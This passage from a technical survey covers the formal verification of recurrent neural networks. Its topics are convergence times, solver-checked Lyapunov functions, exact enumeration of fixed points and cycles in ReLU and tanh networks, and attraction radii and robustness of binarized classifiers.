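neuron 4    0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1
neuron 5    0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1
```

Neuron 3 switches on when neurons 1 and 2 have gone through their four states. It switches on neuron 4, whose negative weights reset neurons 1 and 2 to 0. Neuron 5 then switches on, and the inputs from neurons 3, 4 and 5 cancel out. They add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for neuron 1 and 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 for neuron 2, so these two neurons go through the same four states again.

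Another three neurons can restart this whole network in the same way. Each addition doubles the transient and adds three steps, so the transient grows from 3 steps to 9, 21, 45 and so on. With 92 neurons, the network takes about 6.4 billion steps to settle. The new weights must override all the earlier neurons at once, so they also grow exponentially, as the energy bound requires.

Convergence can also take exponentially long when the neurons update in turn. Goles and Martinez make two copies of a network and connect each neuron only to neurons in the other copy. While the neurons of one copy update in turn, they read only values from the other copy, which isn't changing, so the result is the same as one synchronous step. This gives symmetric networks of n neurons that need at least 2^(n/6) rounds.

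The order of updates can greatly affect how long a network takes to stabilise. Haken and Luby (1988), in *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks*, study the rule that always flips the neuron whose change lowers the energy most. They build a chain of modules in which each change entering a module produces two at its output, so k modules turn one flip into 2ᵏ. Flipping a randomly chosen unstable neuron at each step instead stabilises the same networks in polynomial time on average.

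Šíma and colleagues measure a network by the number of bits M needed to write it down, which takes the size of the weights into account. Each step that lowers the energy reaches a new energy value, and weights that fit into M bits can produce at most 2^O(√M) different values, which limits the convergence time. Their counter network takes 2^Ω(M^(1/3)) steps to converge, and they leave the gap between the two bounds open.

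Šíma and colleagues use the same counter to prove that a symmetric Hopfield network with 6n + 2 neurons can simulate any asymmetric network of n neurons that settles, taking four steps for each original step. So symmetry guarantees that a network settles, but its computation before then can be as complicated as an asymmetric network's.

### Checking an energy function with a solver

For networks without symmetric weights there is no standard energy formula, but a solver can check a proposed one. Given a function V and the update map f, it searches for a state that is not fixed and whose energy does not fall:

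∃x: f(x) ≠ x and V(f(x)) ≥ V(x)

A solver can search for a state that the update changes without lowering the energy. If there is no such state, every trajectory of a network with finitely many states ends at a fixed point. The query contains one copy of the update step, even if the network takes billions of steps to settle.

Asynchronous update needs a similar query, in which the solver also chooses the neuron that flips. The eight-state network has asymmetric weights, since neuron 3 receives signals from the other two but sends none back. A suitable energy for it is

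V(x) = 2 if x₁ ≠ x₂, plus 1 if x₃ differs from x₁ OR x₂

When neuron 1 or 2 flips, it starts to agree with the other, so the first part falls by 2 while the second rises by at most 1. When neuron 3 flips, the second part falls by 1. The query therefore has no solution. V is at most 3 and falls by at least 1 with every change, so no order of updates produces more than three changes. In general, a solver can establish such time limits by searching for a change that lowers V by less than 1, instead of one that doesn't lower V.

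Every finite network that always settles has an energy function: the number of steps left before it settles. But describing this function may be as hard as running the network from every state, so the method depends on finding a V that is simple enough to write down. If the solver finds a state where V fails to fall, this rules out V as an energy function, but the network may still settle.

Real-valued networks need stronger conditions, because a quantity can keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts without reaching its minimum. V must be continuous and equal to 0 at the fixed point, and at every other state it must be positive and fall. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function. If f is also continuous and the network stays in a bounded region where V has these properties, every trajectory in that region converges to the fixed point. No method can find such a proof for every stable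 network, since global stability is undecidable in general.

### Learning a function and trying to refute it

One way to find V is to let a learning program propose functions and a solver refute them. Take two ReLU neurons, where neuron 1 computes max(0, 2x₂) and neuron 2 computes max(0, x₁/4). From any non-negative state, two steps halve both values, so the network converges to (0, 0). Let the learner try functions of the form V(x) = x₁ + c·x₂:

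1. It starts with c = 1. The solver finds the counterexample (0, 1), which leads to (2, 0) and raises V from 1 to 2.
2. The learner adds (0, 1) to its list of samples. V falls there only if c is greater than 2, so it tries c = 5. The solver answers with (1, 0), which leads to (0, ¼) and raises V from 1 to 1.25.
3. Both samples together require c to lie between 2 and 4, and the learner tries c = 3. V then goes from x₁ + 3x₂ to ¾x₁ + 2x₂, which is smaller for every non-negative state except (0, 0). The solver finds no counterexample, and the proof is complete.

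In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues run this loop with a feedforward neural network as V. They analyse differential equations, so V has to fall continuously over time instead of at each step. Gradient descent trains V on a set of sample points, and the SMT solver Z3 searches the region for a point other than the equilibrium where V is not positive or does not fall. The program adds each counterexample to the samples, along with 20 random points nearby, because training otherwise tends to correct V at a single point and leave it failing next to that point.

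Abate and colleagues use neurons that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, so the formulas for their test systems are all polynomials, which Z3 can decide completely. On a system with two variables, a V with two hidden neurons took 0.06 seconds for a circle of radius 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200. At radius 500 it failed within the limits they set, but a V with 50 hidden neurons succeeded in 12 seconds. They can't guarantee that the loop ends, since the learner might produce wrong candidates forever.

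Choosing good samples becomes harder as the number of variables grows. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the set of states that converge to the fixed point fills a shrinking fraction of any box around that set, approaching zero, so random samples almost always fall outside the set. The paper's training method searches for useful samples by gradient descent and enlarges the box during training.

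Some methods restrict V so that no loop is needed. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on single-layer ReLU recurrent networks that finds a quadratic V by solving matrix inequalities, which requires a lot of computation for networks with many neurons. The paper's own method trains the dynamics and V together and corrects the dynamics wherever V would not decrease. The resulting model is stable by construction, but the method doesn't help with an existing network.

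### How large a region the proof covers

Many controlled systems are stable only near their target, so the aim is to certify a region of attraction, a set of starting states that all converge to the target. For binary networks, the attraction radius plays a similar role. Showing that V falls everywhere in a box does not prove that trajectories starting there converge, because they may leave the box and enter states where V has not been shown to fall.

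The two ReLU neurons show how to deal with this. Suppose a solver has checked V = x₁ + 3x₂ only for values between 0 and 1. The state (0, 1) leads to (2, 0), which is outside the box. But a step can leave the box only by making x₁, and therefore V, greater than 1. A trajectory that starts with V below 1 can't leave the box, because V would have to rise. The states with V below 1 therefore form a certified region of attraction. They fill one sixth of the box, although every state in the box converges.

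Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, apply this method to ReLU controllers with 177 parameters. Their two test systems are an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. The verifier divides the box into cells and uses integer programming to find the largest possible change of V in each cell. If every maximum is negative, V falls throughout the box. The ReLU encoding is exact, but the motion of the pendulum and the vehicle is nonlinear, so the program encloses it between linear bounds. The proof may therefore fail even when V does fall throughout the box.

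Training, verification and enlargement of the region together took about one to six minutes on average, depending on the system and the type of V. For the pendulum, the best type of V certified an average area of 132 within a box of area 576, compared with 60 for a quadratic function. Checking further rings around the box, without retraining, raised these averages to 821 and 324. For the vehicle, the quadratic function's final area was more than twice that of any neural one, so a more flexible V does not always certify a larger area.

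Integer programming can also compare a neural controller with a slower one that is known to be stable. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, do this for a power converter with two state variables. They designed the slower controller to tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1 in its output, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The solver proved that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.073, so the network's error stays within that tolerance and the system ends up within a small set around its target. In their tests, solving time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

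### Close to the fixed point

The drop in V shrinks to 0 as the state approaches the fixed point, so near that point it is smaller than the solver's numerical tolerance. In the example with two ReLU neurons, V can fall by as little as a quarter of its value. At V = 0.000001 the drop may be only 0.00000025, which a solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 can't distinguish from no drop.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target for this reason. Their result can guarantee that the system gets close to the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier methods that check V only approximately, and presents a method that also covers the states near the equilibrium.

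Another remedy is to use a linear approximation near the target and a solver elsewhere. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the SMT solver dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions for a system with three state variables, in which a neural controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height. Close to the target, the eigenvalues of the linear approximation all have real parts of about −7.5 or less, so small deviations die out.

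These certified systems have only two or three state variables, even though their controllers contain many more neurons. A controller's neurons only pass signals within one step, whereas every neuron in a recurrent network is a state variable. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two neurons but 10²⁰ for twenty. Verifying a larger recurrent network this way would require a V that a solver can check without dividing the state space so finely.

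## Fixed points and cycles when neurons take real values

Each neuron in a ReLU network is active on one side of a boundary in the state space and inactive on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into activation regions. Within a region, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the network acts as a linear map plus a constant, and its fixed points there are the solutions of a system of linear equations. A program can therefore list the fixed points of a ReLU network exactly, even though the network has infinitely many states. This is difficult because n neurons can create up to 2ⁿ regions.

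### An example with four regions

Take two ReLU neurons that inhibit each other:

```
next x1 = max(0, 1 − 2·x2)
next x2 = max(0, 1 − 2·x1)
```

Neuron 1 is active when x₂ is below ½, and neuron 2 is active when x₁ is below ½, which gives four regions. In each region, the next value of an active neuron is its input sum and that of an inactive neuron is 0, so we can solve for a state that equals its successor. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in that region.

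| Active neurons | Equations | Solution | In the assumed region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ = 1 − 2x₂, x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ | (⅓, ⅓) | Yes |
| Only neuron 1 | x₁ = 1 − 2x₂, x₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Only neuron 2 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Neither | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | No, both neurons are active there |

The last solution is called "virtual" because it solves the equations but is not a fixed point of the network, which goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every state belongs to one of the four regions, so the other three solutions are the network's only fixed points.

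The eigenvalues of a region's matrix show whether a fixed point attracts nearby states, because each step multiplies a small deviation by that matrix. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, the deviation dies out. If any is above 1, the fixed point is unstable. At (⅓, ⅓) the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so deviations double at every step. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) both eigenvalues are 0, and nearby states reach the fixed point exactly within two steps. (Eigenvalues can be inconclusive if the largest has absolute value 1 or if the fixed point lies on the boundary between regions.)

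The network has two attracting fixed points and one unstable one, but it doesn't settle from every start. The state (1, 1) leads back to (0, 0), so these two states form a cycle that the list of fixed points doesn't show.

To find cycles of period 2, choose one region for each of the two states, which gives 16 combinations, and solve f(f(x)) = x for each. In general there are up to 2ⁿᵏ combinations for n neurons and period k. Here nine of the 16 solutions are real. Three are the fixed points again, and the other six form three cycles:

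```
(0, 0)   <--> (1, 1)       attracting
(1/3, 0) <--> (1, 1/3)     unstable
(0, 1/3) <--> (1/3, 1)     unstable
```

The stability of a cycle depends on the product of the matrices along it. For the cycle between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the product is zero, while for the other two it has an eigenvalue of 4.

This network has no cycles longer than two steps. After two steps, the new x₁ depends only on the old x₁: it is 0 up to ¼, 4x₁ − 1 between ¼ and ½, and 1 from ½ upwards. Repeating the two steps takes every value below ⅓ to 0 and every value above ⅓ to 1, and the same holds for x₂. So if x₁ and x₂ start on opposite sides of ⅓, the network settles at a fixed point. If they start on the same side, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network ends up alternating from five ninths of the starting states with both values between 0 and 1, so even a complete list of fixed points does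 not prove convergence.

Sometimes the linear equations have no solution or infinitely many. For the neuron max(0, 1 − x), the equation for period 2 in the active region is x = 1 − (1 − x), which holds for every x. The search then returns the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of separate cycles.

### One integer program for all regions

With 60 neurons there can be about 10¹⁸ regions, too many to solve one by one, but a single MILP can search them all. It combines the fixed-point condition with the big-M constraints for ReLU neurons, in which the binary variable dᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active.

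In the example, suppose the solver first sets d₁ = 0. Then x₁ = 0, which forces x₂ = 1, so the only fixed point left is (0, 1). This rules out the region with no active neurons without solving its equations separately. In a larger network, if fixing 10 of 60 binary variables leads to a contradiction, the solver can discard up to 2⁵⁰ regions at once.

The search for cycles benefits in the same way. An inactive neuron outputs 0, which makes the other neuron active at the next step. For period 2, this rule excludes exactly the seven combinations with virtual solutions, so each of the remaining nine has a valid solution.

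As in a binary network, the solver lists all fixed points by blocking each one it finds. After finding (1, 0), it can require d₁ = 0 or d₂ = 1, which removes the whole region. This misses no other fixed point if the region's equations have only one solution. The final list is complete for states within the big-M bounds, apart from possible rounding errors in the solver.

An MILP that searches for cycles can require two real-valued states to differ by at least some chosen amount, but not merely to be different. It is safer to list all solutions of fᵏ(x) = x and discard those with a period shorter than k. SMT solvers accept strict inequalities, so they can require the states to differ without setting a minimum amount.

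Other tools construct the regions explicitly. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) converts a ReLU network into a list of regions with their linear maps, then uses the list to find stable fixed points and their regions of attraction within a given domain. *Hyperlyve* (2026) enumerates regions in parallel and combines the enumeration with exact Lyapunov certificates.

### SCYFI: using virtual solutions to guide the search

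Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, found a much faster way to search, at the cost of completeness. They study ReLU networks trained to imitate measured systems, such as a neuron's electrical activity. Their algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), works as follows for period k:

1. Choose k regions at random, one for each state of the cycle.
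2. Solve the linear equations for a cycle through those regions.
3. If every state lies in its assumed region, the cycle is real. Record it if it is new.
4. Otherwise, switch to the regions in which the states actually lie, and solve again.
5. After a set number of attempts, start again from random regions.

In the two-neuron example, a search for fixed points might start in the region with no active neurons. Solving the fixed-point equation for that region gives (0, 0), which lies in the region where both neurons are active, so SCYFI solves the equation there next and finds (⅓, ⅓).

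In tests on two-neuron networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding its first cycle grew only linearly with the period. In larger networks with one planted fixed point and weights of typical size, the effort grew roughly with the square of the number of neurons. These tests measure how quickly SCYFI finds one fixed point or cycle, not whether it finds them all. One network trained on recordings from a rodent's neuron had a stable cycle of 39 steps that reproduced the cell's spikes.

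The search can also get stuck. Consider this network, which has fixed points at (1, 0) and (1, 1):

```
next x1 = max(0, 2·x1 − 1)
next x2 = max(0, 2·x2 − 2·x1 + 1)
```

If the search starts with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, the equations give (0, −1), where neuron 2 is inactive. Solving again with neuron 2 inactive gives (0, 0), where neuron 2 is active. The search alternates between these two virtual solutions until it runs out of attempts. Half of all random starts end this way.

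Eisenmann and colleagues point out that with enough random starts, SCYFI will almost certainly begin in every region. But this takes longer than checking each region once. A network of 10 neurons has 1,024 regions, and by their formula SCYFI needs about 4,700 random starts for a 99% chance of hitting a particular one. It needs about 11,800 for the same chance of hitting them all.

They also prove that SCYFI finds fixed points quickly under certain conditions. Their networks have the update map Az + W·max(0, z) + h, where A is a diagonal matrix. The theorem restricts the signs and sizes of the parameters and requires ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1, where the norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. But the condition on the norms alone implies that any two states move closer together at every step. Such a network has exactly one fixed point and no cycles, so running it would find the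 fixed point. Most trained networks don't meet the condition. Of 361 that Eisenmann and colleagues examined, more than 95% had matrix norms between 1 and 3.

SCYFI is therefore good at finding cycles but can't prove that it has found them all. An MILP solver could check for missed fixed points after excluding the regions that contain the ones SCYFI found.

### Low-rank networks have far fewer regions

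The limit of 2ⁿ regions is reached only if every combination of active neurons occurs, but in some networks most combinations are impossible. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) use this to find all fixed points of networks whose weight matrix has a low rank R. In such a network, all signals between neurons pass through R shared quantities, which determine the state of every neuron at a fixed point.

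With R = 2, the two shared quantities are coordinates in a plane, and each neuron switches on or off along a line. A hundred lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces, so a network of 100 neurons needs at most 5,051 systems of two equations instead of about 10³⁰. For n neurons and general R, the limit is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, r) for r from 0 to R, which grows like nᴿ when R is fixed.

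Unlike SCYFI, this method guarantees that no fixed point is missing, and Pals and colleagues note that it may need less computation than approximate methods. The guarantee is practical only for low ranks, because a network of 100 neurons with rank 20 could have about 7 × 10²⁰ regions. It also covers only fixed points. Each state of a cycle can lie in a different region, so a search for cycles of period k would face up to 5,051ᵏ combinations even in the rank-2 network.

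The same counting method applies to the network with the 39-step cycle. Its 20 ReLUs have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of active units, but because the network has only six state variables, the ReLUs divide its state space into at most 60,460 regions. Finding all its fixed points is therefore feasible, but an exhaustive search for 39-step cycles would have to consider more than 10¹⁸⁶ combinations.

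### Where the basins meet

Unstable fixed points and cycles often mark the boundaries between basins of attraction, so they matter even though the network rarely stays near them. In the two-neuron example, the lines x₁ = ⅓ and x₂ = ⅓ separate the starting states that settle from those that end up alternating. These lines consist of the stable manifolds of the unstable fixed point and the unstable cycles, where the stable manifold of a fixed point or cycle is the set of states that converge to it.

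Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) compute these boundaries region by region in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*. They start at a saddle, a fixed point or cycle that attracts states in some directions and repels them in others. Within the saddle's region, the stable manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value give its directions. Their program samples points on this flat piece, runs the network backwards from them until the trajectories enter neighbouring regions, and fits the next piece of the manifold through the points reached there.

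Running the network backwards requires every state to have only one predecessor. The two-neuron example can't be run backwards, because it sends all states with both values above ½ to (0, 0). To discourage this, Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty during training. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions made the trained networks almost fully invertible.

One network of 25 neurons, six of them with ReLUs, was trained on recordings from a cortical neuron. It has a stable fixed point, which corresponds to the resting cell, and a 38-step cycle, which corresponds to spiking. The fixed point is about 1.2 units from the boundary between the two basins of attraction, and the lowest point of the cycle is about 2.3 units from it, so a smaller push can dislodge the network from the resting state.

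The method depends on knowing all the saddles, and its random samples can miss a region that the manifold enters. A network with six ReLUs has only 64 regions, so finding every saddle that is a fixed point is easy, but saddles can also be cycles.

The unstable manifold consists of the states that lead back to the saddle when the network runs backwards. If it crosses the saddle's stable manifold, the network is chaotic and has infinitely many cycles, so they cannot all be listed. The program computes both manifolds from sampled points, so a crossing it finds is not proven without rigorous error bounds.

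### Continuous time

Some recurrent networks change continuously instead of in steps. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the region-by-region search for fixed points still works for these networks, with only a small change to SCYFI. Each region again has a system of linear equations, whose solution may be real or virtual.

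Cycles are harder, because a continuous trajectory can cross a region boundary at any moment. Brändle and colleagues treat a cycle as a loop through a sequence of regions. The unknowns are the loop's starting point and the time it spends in each region. An exact formula describes the motion inside each region, so the conditions for crossing each boundary and returning to the start give as many equations as unknowns. A numerical solver took less than 15 seconds for networks with fewer than 40 neurons and 30 ReLUs. But the solver needs an initial guess of the sequence of regions, so it can't rule out cycles through other sequences.

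For some smooth networks, a formula can prove that cycles exist without any search. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casoni, Guidi and colleagues, 2025) studies two tanh neurons in which x₁ changes at the rate −tanh(ωx₂) and x₂ at the rate tanh(ωx₁). The product cosh(ωx₁)·cosh(ωx₂) stays constant along every trajectory, and the curves on which it is constant are closed loops. Every trajectory except the one that starts at (0, 0) is therefore a cycle.

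This proof doesn't apply to a program that simulates the network with Euler's method, which takes short, straight steps in the current direction of motion. The loops are convex, so a step along the tangent always ends outside the loop. The product therefore rises at every step, and in exact arithmetic the simulated network never returns to an earlier state.

### Networks of tanh neurons

Tanh networks have no regions in which they are linear, so researchers usually search for their fixed points numerically. The standard method minimises q(x), the squared distance between a state x and its successor, from many starting states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 states that the network visited while classifying reviews. It notes that q usually has many local minima, some of which are slow points, where the state still changes,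 but very little. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) searches from six starting states for each of two rhythms and accepts a fixed point if q is below 10⁻¹⁰.

Even such a strict threshold can accept a slow point. The neuron tanh(2x + 0.53285) moves by only about 0.000005 at x = −0.707, so q is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and passes the test. But the neuron's only fixed point is near 0.987. A trajectory that starts at −1 takes roughly 1,200 steps to pass the slow point, then converges to the fixed point. Changing the constant to 0.53283 creates two fixed points near −0.707, so a proof about a real-valued network may hold only for its exact weights.

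Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, search along a curve instead of from separate starting points. They choose a direction c and define a directional fibre as the set of all states at which the network's next change is a multiple of c. This set normally forms one or more curves, and it contains every fixed point because a change of zero is zero times c. Their networks have no constant inputs, so 0 is always a fixed point. Starting from 0, the program can follow the curve and record a fixed point wherever the multiple reaches zero.

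For a single neuron tanh(2x), the fibre is the whole number line, and following it in both directions finds all three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.9575. With more neurons, the fibre can consist of several separate curves, and the program may follow only one. Katz and Reggia prove that if the weight matrix is invertible, they can choose each step so that the program never jumps to another part of the fibre. The curve it follows may still not contain every fixed point. In one network of 64 neurons, the program found 694 fixed points that a standard numerical search missed, but failed to find 476 that the standard search found.

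Rounding makes it hard to confirm that a point found by a search is a fixed point. Katz and Reggia reject a point if its computed change is larger than rounding errors could explain. A point that passes may be close to a true fixed point, but the test doesn't prove that one exists. The test's error bound also relies on an estimate for the computer's tanh function, based on 65,536 sample values.

A numerical search becomes a proof if the program confirms each fixed point and rules out the rest of the state space. For the neuron tanh(2x), every fixed point lies between −1 and 1, and a few intervals are enough:

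- Between −0.4 and 0.4, the slope of tanh(2x) is always above 1, so tanh(2x) − x keeps rising and can be zero only once, at x = 0.
- Between 0.4 and 0.6, tanh(2x) is at least 0.66, so it can't equal x. The same reasoning excludes 0.6 to 0.8, where it is at least 0.83, and 0.8 to 0.9, where it is at least 0.92.
- Between 0.9 and 1, tanh(2x) lies between 0.94 and 0.97 and its slope is at most 0.21. It starts above x, ends below it and crosses it exactly once.

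The negative side is a mirror image, so there are exactly three fixed points. For networks with more neurons, boxes replace the intervals, and an interval version of Newton's method can prove that a box contains exactly one fixed point. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and slow points increase it further. For tanh(2x + 0.53285), the test used between 0.4 and 0.9 can exclude an interval only if the interval is shorter than the step the neuron would take from the interval's lower end. Getting past the slow point therefore takes roughly 1,200 intervals, about the same as the number of steps in the trajectory.

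## Local robustness: how large a disturbance leaves the outcome unchanged

A stable state u of a binary network is robust to r errors if the network returns to u from every state that differs from u in at most r neurons. The largest such r is the attraction radius of u. A complete list of fixed points and cycles does not show this radius, which matters in an associative memory because recall starts from a damaged copy of a pattern.

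### The radius query

The states within r flips of u form a Hamming ball, which a single linear inequality describes. A neuron that is on in u counts as an error when xᵢ = 0, and a neuron that is off in u counts as an error when xᵢ = 1. For u = 11110, the ball is

```
(1 − x1) + (1 − x2) + (1 − x3) + (1 − x4) + x5 ≤ r
```

The encoding adds T unrolled steps and asks for a state in the ball that has not reached u:

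∃x: d(x, u) ≤ r and fᵀ(x) ≠ u

Because u is a constant, the second condition is one clause, which requires at least one neuron to differ from its value in u after T steps. If the solver reports "unsat", every state in the ball reaches u within T steps and stays there because u is stable.

A solution shows only that the network has not returned to the fixed point from some disturbed state within T steps. As with the stabilisation query, the user can run the network from that state to see whether it returns later, settles at another fixed point or enters a cycle. If it returns after 12 steps, the user can raise T to 12 and repeat the query. If it never returns, r is larger than the attraction radius and the query will have a solution for every T.

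The solver can also search for states that never return, by adding the constraint fᵀ⁺ᵖ(x) = fᵀ(x). Every solution is then on a different fixed point or cycle after T steps. For symmetric weights, p = 2 is enough. If this search finds nothing but the original query still has solutions, T is too small to decide the question. Setting T to a proven limit on the stabilisation time avoids this problem. The limit only has to hold for states in the ball, so the user can add the ball's inequality to the stabilisation query.

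If a ball of radius r contains a state that fails to return, so does every larger ball, so bisection finds the attraction radius. An integer program can instead minimise d(x, u) over the states that fail to return, and the radius is one less than the minimum. (A catalogue of optimisation problems at the Swedish university KTH uses the minimum itself as the attraction radius, so its values are one higher.)

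### One step is easy, two are hard

If the network has only one step to recover, a program can compute the radius without a solver. Recovery fails if any neuron is wrong, so the program can check each neuron separately. Suppose a ±1 neuron with a threshold of 0 should stay at +1 and receives contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from its inputs, which add up to 10. Flipping an input reverses its contribution, so the most damaging flip is that of the input with the largest positive contribution. Flipping the 4 lowers the sum to 2, and flipping the 3 as well lowers it to −4. The neuron therefore tolerates one flip but not two. The one-step radius is the smallest tolerance of any neuron.

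Under synchronous update, the problem is already NP-hard with two steps, as Floréen and Orponen (1993) proved in *Attraction Radii in Binary Hopfield Nets Are Hard to Compute*. Computing the attraction radius with no limit on the number of steps is also NP-hard. Even approximating this radius is hard unless P = NP, according to Floréen (1992) in *Computational Complexity Problems in Neural Associative Memories*.

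Examining neurons separately no longer works for two steps, because an error at the second step can require several particular neurons to be wrong together after the first. Flips that make one of these neurons wrong may keep another correct. Even in a single step, it is hard to find flips that give many neurons the required values at once. *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets* (Floréen and Orponen, 1989) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any state other than a given stable state u reaches u in one step, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

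These are worst-case results, and a simple test can still prove some two-step radii. Suppose that in a network of 100 neurons, two neurons tolerate five flips and the others tolerate at least nine. The one-step radius is 5. After nine flips, only the two weaker neurons can be wrong at the next step, and two errors are within the one-step radius, so the second step corrects them. The two-step radius is therefore at least 9. The test is sound, but it is incomplete because it assumes that the same flips can make all the weaker neurons wrong at once.

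### Five neurons and a tie

The rule for ties can change the radius even when a network stores only one pattern. For example, a network of five ±1 neurons with thresholds of 0 can store a pattern u by the Hebbian rule, with the weight matrix W = uuᵀ − I. The weight between two different neurons is then wᵢⱼ = uᵢuⱼ, and no neuron has a connection to itself.

Suppose k neurons start with the wrong value. A neuron that starts right receives signals from 4 − k right neurons and k wrong ones, so its sum is 4 − 2k times its correct value. A neuron that starts wrong receives signals from 5 − k right neurons and k − 1 wrong ones, so its sum is 6 − 2k times its correct value.

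With one error, both factors are positive, and every neuron is right after one step. With two errors, the wrong neurons recover, but the three right ones each have a sum of 0. Floréen and Orponen define sgn(0) as +1, so these neurons stay right if their correct value is +1 and become wrong if it is −1. The one-step radius is therefore 2 for the all-ones pattern and 1 for any pattern that contains a −1.

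Allowing more steps gives these results under synchronous update:

| Stored pattern | One-step radius | Attraction radius | Smallest disturbance that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five +1s | 2 | 3 | 4 flips, which lead to the mirror image |
| Four +1s, then −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 flips including neuron 5, which lead to a cycle of period 2 |
| Five −1s | 1 | 1 | 2 flips, which lead to the mirror image |

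For the all-ones pattern, a state with three errors has two after one step and none after two steps. The query with r = 3 therefore has a counterexample for T = 1 but none for T = 2. For the second pattern, the query with r = 3 has a counterexample for every T, because the state (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1) alternates with (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) forever.

The attraction radius depends on the tie rule. If a neuron keeps its old value at a tie, the radius is 2 for every pattern. If the encoding allows either output at a tie, as Lazarus and Kochenderfer's does, a solver can prove only a radius of 1, whichever pattern the network stores.

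The attraction radius also depends on the update order. When three neurons in the all-ones network are wrong and one of them updates first, it corrects itself and the network recovers. If a correct neuron updates first, it becomes wrong and the network goes to the mirror image. The attraction radius over all asynchronous orders is therefore 2, one less than under synchronous update.

### Robustness of binarized classifiers

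Exact methods for robustness come largely from work on binarized classifiers, which are feedforward. A classifier is robust at an image if no image within a certain distance of it gets a different label. Unrolling a recurrent threshold network for T steps produces a feedforward network with T layers, similar to these classifiers.

Narodytska and colleagues tested their 2017 SAT encoding on classifiers of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. A disturbance could change every pixel by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the time limit was 300 seconds per formula. Depending on the size of the disturbance, the SAT solver solved the formulas for 180 to 191 of 200 images, in just under 80 seconds on average. An integer programming solver solved only 130 to 165.

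They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. The solver picks a disturbance and the first layer's output, then checks whether the remaining layers would turn this output into a wrong label. If not, it identifies which neuron values prevent this and rules out every output that contains them. This more than halved the average time on the same digits but settled slightly fewer images. In a recurrent network, the split would naturally come after the first step.

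Digits on a patterned background were harder. With disturbances of one grey level, the split method settled 191 of 200 images and proved that 138 were robust. With five grey levels, it settled 116 images. It proved that four of these were robust and found a disturbance that changed the label for each of the other 112.

Kim and Luedtke improved the integer-programming approach in 2025. They measure a disturbance by its total size over all 784 pixels, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. For binary states this total is the number of flips, so it corresponds directly to r. Their nine networks for classifying digits have 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons.

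Earlier methods solved a separate integer program for each wrong label, or nine per digit. Kim and Luedtke add a binary variable for each wrong label and require exactly one of them to be 1, so a single program covers all nine. On the largest classifier, this reduced the typical time from 2,852 to 711 seconds. The radius query doesn't need this step because its final clause already allows any neuron to be the wrong one.

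The layer-by-layer search for facts about constant neurons and pairs of related neurons starts with essentially the one-step radius calculation. For each neuron in the first layer, it applies the whole disturbance to the pixels that affect the neuron most and checks whether the neuron's output can change. With a limit of one hour per query, the full method solved 431 of 445 queries, compared with 376 for the single program without these facts.

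The table shows the largest disturbance each method proved harmless, averaged over ten images:

| Hidden layers | One program per label | One program for all labels | With facts about neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 | 6.15 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| 200, 100, 100, 100 | 4.51 | 5.06 | 6.49 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

Without the added facts, the largest disturbance proven harmless shrinks as layers are added to the first classifier's design. Adding the facts makes this disturbance as large for the four-layer version as for the two-layer one. This is encouraging for unrolled networks, although the classifiers have different weights and may differ in their true robustness. The figures are lower bounds, since a classifier may tolerate larger disturbances than a solver can verify in an hour.

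### Proofs that a separate program can check

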